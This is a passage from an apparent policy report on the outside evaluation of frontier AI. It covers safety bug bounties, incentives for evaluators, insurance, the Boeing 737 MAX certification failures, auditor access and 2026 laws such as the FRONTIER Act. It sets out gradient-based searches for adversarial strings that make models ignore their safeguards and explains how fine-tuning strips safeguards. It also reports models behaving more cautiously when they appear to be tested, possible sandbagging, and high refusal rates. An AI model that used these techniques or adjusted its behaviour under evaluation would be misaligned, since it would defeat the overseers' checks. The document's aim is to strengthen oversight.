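A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to anyone who reports a fault in a company's products. Bounties are common in computer security, and AI companies now offer them for some safety flaws too. OpenAI started its scheme with rewards of up to $20,000 and asked researchers to report problems with the models' behaviour through a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

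In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems such as prompt injection, in which an attacker's hidden text hijacks an AI agent. Rewards went up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. The scheme excludes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions, through private schemes limited to biological dangers. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 as of May 2026. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical review on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Google's terms.

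| Scheme | What it pays for | Highest reward | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Faults in software such as ChatGPT | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The top amounts are for exceptional critical faults |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets | $7,500 | Prompt injections must work at least half the time |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | By application, with a confidentiality agreement |
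| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | By application, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Harmful actions by AI, leaks of users' data and similar faults | $20,000 | Nothing for prohibited content |

Rewards have risen quickly. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and later up to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security faults more than fourfold on average. Higher rewards may mean that the flaws have become harder to find, or that the companies care more about them. If skilled people try for a reward and nobody claims it, finding the flaw probably takes more effort than the reward is worth to them. But a well-funded attacker may be willing to spend far more than $50,000.

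Bounties can get a lot of searching done for little money. One Anthropic challenge attracted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 conversations with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, including one that found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic therefore paid an average of about 18 cents per conversation, or $162 per participant, and almost all the participants got nothing. People will accept those odds for an interesting puzzle that takes a few evenings, but hardly anyone could accept them for a search that costs $10 million.

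The safety bounties also exclude much of what an evaluator should worry about. None of the schemes in the table specifically covers sandbagging, hidden objectives or models that behave better in tests. OpenAI's 50% rule seems particularly unwise, because someone who tries an attack with a 10% success rate ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accepts some less reliable attacks if the damage would be serious, but the researcher has to prove that the result wasn't a fluke.

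Companies judge the reports themselves. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to deserve a reward. Participants in its program may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) likewise put every prompt and finding under a confidentiality agreement. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but the secrecy means that outsiders can't tell whether a company rejects valid reports, and a participant who feels cheated can't show anyone the evidence.

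The same problem makes it hard to know whether the public scheme works. According to the forum review, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six findings, and its payouts over the previous three months averaged $250, the minimum. The review's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But few people may have looked, or OpenAI may have rejected too many reports. Publishing the number of rejected reports, with reasons, would help settle the question without revealing dangerous details.

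Companies can also pay outside teams to look for flaws in a more organised way. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would join its staff in attacking its systems. Hired teams can spend weeks on a difficult problem, while bounties attract ideas from people nobody would have thought to hire. A developer that wants to find flaws should probably use both, but it still chooses the team and sets the rewards.

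### Whether rewarded critics exaggerate

The AI Evaluator Forum's proposed ban on results-based pay for embedded evaluators would cover bonuses for finding flaws as well as bonuses for reassuring results. An evaluator who could earn a large bonus for finding flaws might describe an ambiguous answer as sabotage, or keep rewording a question until the model gives an alarming answer.

Exaggeration is easier to control for some claims than for others. If an evaluator says that a certain prompt makes a certain version of a model write insecure code, a judge can test the claim by running the prompt. A claim that the behaviour shows a dangerous hidden objective is much harder to check. A contract could therefore pay for behaviour that someone else can reproduce, and leave its interpretation to people with no financial stake in it. This would underpay an evaluator who had good but indirect evidence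 of something serious, which is another reason to pay evaluators for searching as well as for what they find.

Minor faults are probably a bigger problem than exaggeration. Suppose a tester can spend a month finding ten minor faults worth $250 each, or spend it looking for a serious flaw, with a 1% chance of finding it. If the serious flaw pays $50,000, looking for it earns an average of $500, while the minor faults earn $2,500. The reward would have to exceed $250,000 before a tester who cared only about money would look for the serious flaw. Developers can reduce the problem by paying little or nothing for minor faults, but then they will miss some that would have led to serious ones.

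A reward for finding flaws makes an evaluator's clean report more convincing, because the evaluator would have gained by finding one. In the example, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to about 1.7% if the evaluator really searched, but leaves it at 5% if it didn't. A reader who knows only that the evaluator earned a flat fee can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

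The Forum's rule still makes sense for embedded evaluators. They see confidential material that a judge may not be able to see, so any exaggeration would be hard to expose. They also depend on the trust of the staff around them, who may say less to someone who earns a bonus for finding flaws. Outsiders who attack a released model have neither problem. It seems reasonable to pay embedded evaluators a salary, check how thoroughly they work, and keep the large rewards for outsiders whose findings anyone with access to the model can reproduce.

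### Insurance as a penalty for missed flaws

An insurance company could bear a penalty that would bankrupt an evaluator. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers would typically choose and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that certify them, and proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative. An insurer that overlooked a flaw would lose its own money when victims filed claims, so it would want good tests. It could also charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them.

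Insurers can also gain from safety measures that no single customer would pay for. LawAI gives the example of fireproofing, which protects the neighbours' houses as well as the owner's. A company that insures the whole street gets most of the benefit. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could pay for a new test once and use it on all their models.

How hard an insurer searches depends on how much it covers. If it covered the full $2 billion of harm in the example, the extra search would save it an average of $30 million, three times what the search costs. If it covered only $300 million, the search would save it an average of $4.5 million, which is less than the search costs, so it would not do the extra search. The cover has to exceed $667 million to make the search worthwhile. A reward has to exceed the same amount, because both put a large sum at stake on a 1.5% chance.

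OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the American think tank CSIS. The law also matters because an insurer, like a developer, pays only when victims can prove their case.

Most insurers are moving away from covering AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 filed in 2026 to exclude it from forthcoming business policies, and that US state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. A few specialist insurers do cover companies that use AI, but their policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million. Insurers have little data on past losses, can't see how their customers use AI, and fear that a fault in one popular model could cause thousands of claims at once.

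A government that required $2 billion of cover today might therefore accidentally ban frontier models, while one that required only what insurers now sell would give insurers little reason to look for rare flaws. But GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer cover in the billions for AI agents by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Governments have also helped before, as when the United States created a federal backstop in 1957 after private insurers refused to cover nuclear power stations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants compulsory insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear scheme, although CSIS points out that the nuclear scheme covers only about a hundred reactors at known sites.

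A developer could also insure itself through a company it owns. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored this. It may be a sensible way to set money aside, but nobody outside the developer would lose anything by missing a flaw. A law requiring insurance would have to exclude such arrangements to avoid reintroducing the developer's conflict of interest.

Insurers also have a conflict of interest when disasters are rare. An insurer that ignores a 2% annual chance of a catastrophe has an 82% chance of ten profitable years in a row. During those years it can charge lower premiums than a more careful competitor, and its managers may have left before the loss occurs. An insurer would also have no financial reason to look for a flaw that could end civilisation, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

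Catastrophe bonds would at least ensure that money is available to pay for a disaster. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors would provide money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose their investment if a defined disaster occurred. Governments could make such bonds a condition of a licence. The bonds' price would reflect how risky investors think a developer is, but investors who can't examine the model may have little basis for that judgment.

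Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a different proposal, in which AI companies would share liability for each other's catastrophic failures. Each company would then have a reason to watch its competitors, and it would have the technical skill to do so, which insurers lack. But companies would also have a reason to exaggerate each other's flaws, and no developer would want to show a competitor its unreleased models. A developer might be more willing to let insurers in, because they don't compete with it. Insurers would still have to find people who could judge a frontier model, and pay them in a way that made them search for flaws.

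## Whether outsiders have the skill and the access to judge a model

The most serious objection to separating evaluation from training is that it might replace biased experts with impartial evaluators who lack the skill and information to judge a model well. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for the companies that build such models. These companies also know how they trained each model, what went wrong during training and which problems they never fully solved.

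### The developers' case

The Frontier Model Forum makes a moderate version of this objection. It wants outside assessments to complement developers' own tests but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems so well. It adds that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that few people both know a dangerous subject and are skilled at drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders also follow no common technical standard, so their results are hard to compare.

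Skilled outside evaluators are scarce. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a lack of skill favours the developer, as a lack of effort does, because either can lower the model's score. Readers may also trust a low score more if it comes from outside the company.

Outsiders know more than developers about some subjects. The Forum accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise to test for highly specialised or classified dangers. A virologist can judge better than an AI engineer whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. Even within machine learning, people have broken published defences of image classifiers despite knowing less about those defences than their makers did.

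The objection is more convincing when it concerns a model's history. An outsider can't easily tell from a model's answers which behaviour the developer rewarded in training, or which fixes it tried and abandoned. But outsiders lack information here rather than skill, and the developer could provide it. The Forum advises developers to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", though it accepts that open-ended testing requires more access than a review. Developers who restrict what outsiders can learn can't fairly complain that outsiders know too little.

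### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator accepts the argument from expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but the manufacturer understands the design far better. For more than 50 years, the FAA has therefore authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

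The FAA used to appoint these designees individually, and each dealt directly with someone at the agency. Under a system it introduced in 2005, the manufacturer appoints them, and its managers handle most of the contact with the agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing had about 1,500 designees. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 employees, including only 24 engineers, for all of Boeing's airliners.

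The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work came to include safety documents for new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

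Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. In October 2018, false readings triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a very similar way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

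### What Boeing knew and the FAA did not

People at Boeing noticed much of the danger years before the crashes. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Four designees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

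In 2015 a designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following year, a designee questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. The FAA did not hear about this second concern. Boeing reviewed it, decided that the software did not violate any requirement, and made only minor adjustments.

Boeing also had commercial reasons to draw little attention to MCAS. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, emphasising it as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A designee agreed with a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later replied that the participants had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that made the software more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots'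 manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

The argument from expertise was partly right, because the insiders did see the problem, but they often told only their employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In some cases, no rule required designees to tell the FAA what they knew.

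Delegation also made it harder for the FAA to notice what was missing. An international review quoted by the committee suggested that the FAA's engineers may have lacked technical insight because they were not involved enough. A regulator that delegates because its staff lack expertise can therefore end up with even less expertise and more reason to delegate.

### The inquiries and the new law

The report by the committee's Democratic staff blamed excessive delegation and an FAA that had grown too close to Boeing. Other inquiries were more restrained but agreed on the main facts. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash and that the system did not ensure designees were adequately independent.

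The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concluded that a complex aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe. It also criticised the way the FAA assesses new versions of old aircraft. Boeing first certified the 737 in 1967, and the rules let it concentrate on what had changed since the previous version. This worked for separate changes but missed how they combined. Further training on one task can change an AI model's behaviour on others, so it would be unwise for evaluators to test only what is new in an updated model, even if its developer argued that this was enough.

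According to a passage of the review quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is involved enough. The safety record supports this, since US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when manufacturers did most of their own certification. But AI lacks aviation's detailed standards and many decades of accident investigations, so a much smaller share of the work is routine enough to delegate safely.

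Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate. In December 2020, Congress partly reversed course with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. The act repealed two earlier instructions for the FAA to speed up certification and make full use of delegation. It also banned putting undue pressure on designees or otherwise interfering with their work.

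The FAA must now approve each designee directly and appoint safety advisers who talk to them throughout a project, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* also lists new rules on disclosing safety-critical systems and more than $75 million over three years for the FAA to recruit and keep technical experts. If an expert costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for about 100 people over the three years. Aviation Week's *New Protections In Place For FAA Designees* adds that manufacturers must survey designees anonymously each year and let them communicate directly with the FAA.

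Congress therefore kept the designees and tried to make it safer for them to speak up. AI developers could copy the direct line fairly easily by letting their safety staff take concerns to an outside evaluator without asking a manager first.

### What each kind of access can reveal

An outsider's skill is of limited use without access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. Some of the methods it describes are still experimental, but it shows that evaluators can do much less when they see only a model's answers.

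Black-box access is enough to find many flaws. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they could make the results of a developer's own tests look slightly too good.

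An evaluator with black-box access has to guess which questions to ask, and can't prove that a flaw is absent. It also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. If a system refuses to help with a weapon, the model may have learned to refuse, or a filter may be blocking an answer the model would otherwise give. In the second case, the system becomes dangerous as soon as somebody gets around the filter.

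**White-box access** lets an evaluator examine a model's weights and activations and calculate gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would affect the output. Suppose an evaluator wants to find a string of 20 tokens that makes a model ignore its safeguards. If each position can hold any of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change one token. An evaluator with only black-box access would have to send every version to the model to find the best one. With white-box access, the evaluator can roughly rank them all with a single gradient calculation, test only the most promising few hundred, and repeat the process.

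Searches like this find nonsensical-looking strings that a person would rarely think to try. Casper and colleagues note that some strings found with open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Attackers can therefore benefit from white-box methods even when a developer keeps its weights secret, and denying evaluators the same methods mostly hinders defenders.

White-box access can also provide some evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a model adapts its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. The auditor could train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model is probably not using that information, although the information might be present in a form the classifier can't detect. In automated auditing games, however, the most successful tools did not need white-box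 access.

Levels of access in between, which Casper and colleagues call grey-box, can also be useful. For example, a developer might reveal how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. An evaluator could then see that the model had nearly given a dangerous answer, even though it refused.

**Fine-tuning access** lets an evaluator train the model further, which can reveal abilities the model normally doesn't show. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a language model's safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may therefore still be able to, which would matter a great deal if someone stole the weights. Fine-tuning was also the most useful method in the UK institute's sandbagging game.

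Customers who fine-tune a model for their own work may weaken its safeguards by accident. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) suggests that evaluators compare a model's safety before and after fine-tuning. A developer that lets customers fine-tune its models has little reason to deny evaluators the same access.

Training records include the data, the code, the settings and the results of the developer's own tests. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and material related to child abuse that others had overlooked. Tests of a finished model might have shown that it produced such material, but not where it had learned to do so. Records can also reveal mistakes such as the penalty that Google accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

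**Interviews** help evaluators learn things that nobody wrote down, such as a test that a manager cancelled. A large archive is also much easier to search with help from somebody who knows where the problems were. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, with some exaggeration, that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none. If the FAA had asked Boeing's designees in private what worried them most about the MAX, it might have quickly learned about the single sensor.

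A developer that wanted to help evaluators at little risk could start by providing records and interviews, which show where to look, and then allow white-box tests or fine-tuning to check specific suspicions. Casper and colleagues also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had. Readers could then tell whether an auditor who reported no problems had examined the model thoroughly or only asked it questions.

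### Leaks, trade secrets and delay

Deep access has drawbacks for developers. The most serious is that someone could steal the weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer could not get the model back. Tlaie and Farrell warn that remote evaluations are vulnerable to hackers, including government hackers.

One solution is for the evaluator's programs to run on the developer's computers and return only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access, because the evaluator can use most white-box methods but can't copy the model. The developer still has to check how much the results reveal. Returning a few of the weights would probably be harmless, but returning the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. Since developers could use this risk as an excuse to refuse awkward requests, somebody else should settle disputes about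 what is safe to return.

Another idea is to give evaluators complete access to a mock model. They would develop their tests on it, and the developer would then run the tests on the real model. This protects the weights well, but an evaluator who notices something odd in the results can't immediately investigate it.

Evaluators can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought this was the best arrangement but that it was not yet feasible. Since then, METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. If 300 employees can access the weights, and each evaluator is as risky as an employee, five evaluators would increase the risk from insiders by less than 2%. Sending a copy of the weights elsewhere would be worse, because it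 would give hackers a second place to attack.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models can't forget it. A confidentiality agreement reduces the risk, as it does for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, since AI companies constantly recruit from each other. But the agreement should still let evaluators report flaws, or the developer could hide its worst problems by calling them secrets.

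Developers have sometimes used weaker arguments against access. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI law, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is partly true, because the code that trains a model does not show what the model has learned. But evaluators want the code so that they can design better tests of the model.

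Deep access can also delay a release, especially if it takes up the time of the developer's busiest staff. An eight-week evaluation that begins two weeks before the planned launch will delay it by six weeks, unless the evaluator rushes. Starting on earlier snapshots would avoid most of the delay, but someone would have to repeat the important tests on the final version. The developer can also save the evaluator time by sharing more information. According to Casper and colleagues, finding the right settings for fine-tuning a model can take weeks or months, and the developer has usually found them already.

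### Combining inside knowledge with outside judgement

Several arrangements try to give evaluators the skill and access of insiders without the developer's motives.

| Who evaluates | Skill | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate team inside the developer | High | Potentially complete | The developer pays and promotes the team |
| Outsiders who work inside the developer | High, but few people are available | Close to an employee's | Sympathy for the staff, and the developer can end the arrangement |
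| A competing developer | High | Usually not much more than a customer's | Rivalry, or an unspoken agreement to be lenient |
| A government institute | High in some subjects, including classified ones | Whatever the developer or the law allows | Political pressure |

Separate evaluation teams inside the developer are quick and cheap to set up, and they can examine a model throughout its development. They are also the arrangement most like Boeing's designees. A developer could make its team more independent by letting the board choose the head, giving the staff a direct line to an outside evaluator, and never tying their bonuses to a launch. The developer would still control the staff's careers, so a separate team works better as a supplement to outside evaluation than as a replacement.

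**Embedded evaluators** work inside the company but have another employer. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed giving evaluators embedded at Anthropic access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic would be able to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Krywko found critics of both parts of this plan. Chiodo expects evaluators who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays to become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects political and commercial motives to influence what Anthropic removes. A company could reduce the risk of capture by replacing evaluators every year or so, though each new one would need time to learn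 how the company works. To reduce the influence of those motives on removals, the evaluators could publish a list of the subjects on which Anthropic had removed something, or ask an outside judge to approve each removal.

Embedded evaluators have still been of some use despite these problems. In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI has extended that monitoring.

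A bigger difficulty may be finding enough people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Matching a developer's staff one for one would be very expensive, but a few specialists in each of training data, reinforcement learning, security and deployment could cover most of the work and move between companies. Tlaie and Farrell suggest starting with the most capable models and the most dangerous uses, which would make the shortage much easier to manage.

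Competing developers have plenty of skilled people. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's testers, but neither provided weights or training records. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most respects. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of whether models invent facts. The refusals prevented many errors but made the models less helpful.

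The exercise showed that competitors can find real faults and also publish results that flatter the other side. However, it covered only models already on sale, so no launch depended on the outcome. A company would be much less willing to show a competitor an unreleased model, because doing so would reveal its progress and perhaps its launch date. If two companies tested each other's models before every release, each might go easy on the other to avoid retaliation. And because the leading companies train their models in similar ways, they may overlook the same tests. Cross-testing seems most useful for sharing methods and checking models after release.

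Government institutes can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which developers and nonprofits mostly can't. They can also test every company's models and learn what is unusual about each one. They have trouble matching AI companies' salaries, but the UK institute already has more than 100 technical staff, compared with the 24 engineers who oversaw Boeing.

Hiring good experts is not enough if their managers can ignore them. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over the rudder cables on the 737 MAX and the lightning protection on the 787. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that, even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced an FAA simulator test of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails. A government institute should therefore design its tests without the developer's help where it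 can, and publish its specialists' conclusions even when its managers disagree.

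## How the laws and agreements of 2026 arrange outside evaluation

Several governments adopted or proposed rules on outside evaluation in 2026, and six leading American companies agreed to hire auditors. Nearly all of these arrangements let the developer choose and pay its own evaluator, and no evaluator seems to earn more for finding a flaw. The arrangements differ much more in what the evaluator may see, who receives its report and whether anyone can act on it.

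### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

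The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord's text leaves open whether these steps will later become law.

The companies did not agree on dates until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. They promised to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same day. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

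Each company therefore has to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards that the auditor will check are due. An auditor who starts early can point out gaps while they are still easy to fix, but may also help design the controls that it later has to judge. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, warns that an evaluator in this position would not be fully objective. She adds that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

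Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and the qualifications and accreditation she recommends would probably bring it business. But her criticism of the accord is correct.

The auditors' job is also unclear. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement in which the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds much broader. A company could satisfy the September version by letting an accounting firm read its procedures, without anyone outside the company testing a model.

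The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and neither the government nor the public has a right to see it. Arthur Andersen also reported to a committee of outside directors at Enron, so this arrangement will help only if the directors are willing to act on bad findings that nobody else has seen.

### The duty to hire an auditor in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must retain an independent third party to audit it each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York had a comparable requirement.

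The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The audit checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. If the framework calls for 5,000 test conversations, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran 5,000 but does not have to ask whether that was enough to catch a rare flaw. A developer whose framework requires little may therefore find the audit easier to pass than one that promised more.

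The penalties are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer the law covers, and later violations cost at most $3 million each. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* (2026) lists it as under deliberation. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

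The bill would require two kinds of outside check. A large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The developer would hire and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result.

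The auditor would have a right to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The developer could require the auditor to work on site and could restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions would protect trade secrets, but an auditor with few notes would struggle to defend an unwelcome conclusion months later. The report would have to describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest among its staff, which would be a clear improvement on most of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored.

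Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge both whether the developer had followed its precautions and whether they were adequate. Its review would also cover the risks of models that the developer uses only internally.

An IVO would report at least every six months. Its report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, much as IEEE's standard requires. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the IVO another seven to say whether they were good enough. The public would get a redacted version. If an official thought the developer had removed too much, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could read the original and decide.

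An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. According to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal possible. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. This power would back an evaluator's findings with the kind of pressure that made Volkswagen explain its emissions.

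### What an IVO would be looking for

The bill covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A flaw that killed 40 people in each of ten incidents would not meet this definition.

A developer would meet the standard for adequate precautions if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so an IVO would have to estimate both. It might find a serious flaw, decide that the model was valuable enough to justify the risk, and give the flaw little space in its report. It would be safer for the IVO to report how likely the flaw was to cause harm and how severe that harm could be, and for a public official to decide whether the benefits justified the risk.

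The bill also doesn't clearly require an IVO to test models. It describes an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions. But anyone applying for a licence would have to explain which benchmarks and methods they planned to use, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements. Those requirements would mostly determine whether IVOs test models themselves or only read the developer's own evaluations.

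### What an IVO would lose by missing a flaw

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the IVO had already reported the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. Of all these arrangements, this exception comes closest to rewarding evaluators for finding flaws, because an IVO that found the flaw would protect its future income.

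The IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and victims would need clear and convincing evidence of this. Some protection is reasonable, because few organisations would evaluate frontier models if one mistake could cost them $2 billion. But with this immunity, the main risk to the IVO would be losing its licence.

The risk of losing its licence may not give an IVO enough reason to search thoroughly. In the earlier example, an extra $10 million of testing has a 1.5% chance of catching a serious flaw that the IVO would otherwise miss. Suppose the licence is worth $100 million in future profit, and the government discovers every missed flaw and always revokes the licence. The extra testing is worth only $1.5 million to the IVO, so it would do the testing only if someone else paid most of the cost.

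The government might also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence if there were only two or three IVOs, because that IVO's clients would have few others to hire. An IVO that knew this would have even less to fear from missing a flaw.

An IVO could try to protect its licence with little effort by listing every weakness it could think of. The bill partly discourages this, because a vague warning without an adequate repair would not save the licence. The developer would discourage it too, since it could hire a less troublesome IVO. It is hard to predict whether an IVO would be more afraid of losing its licence or its client. But the client could leave within a year, while a catastrophic flaw might never be discovered.

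The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules. Developers would have a year to retain an IVO after the first IVO with room for a client was licensed. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and the first such licence followed in April 2028, developers could wait until April 2029 to retain one, and the first reports might not arrive until that October.

### How the bill changed from the discussion draft

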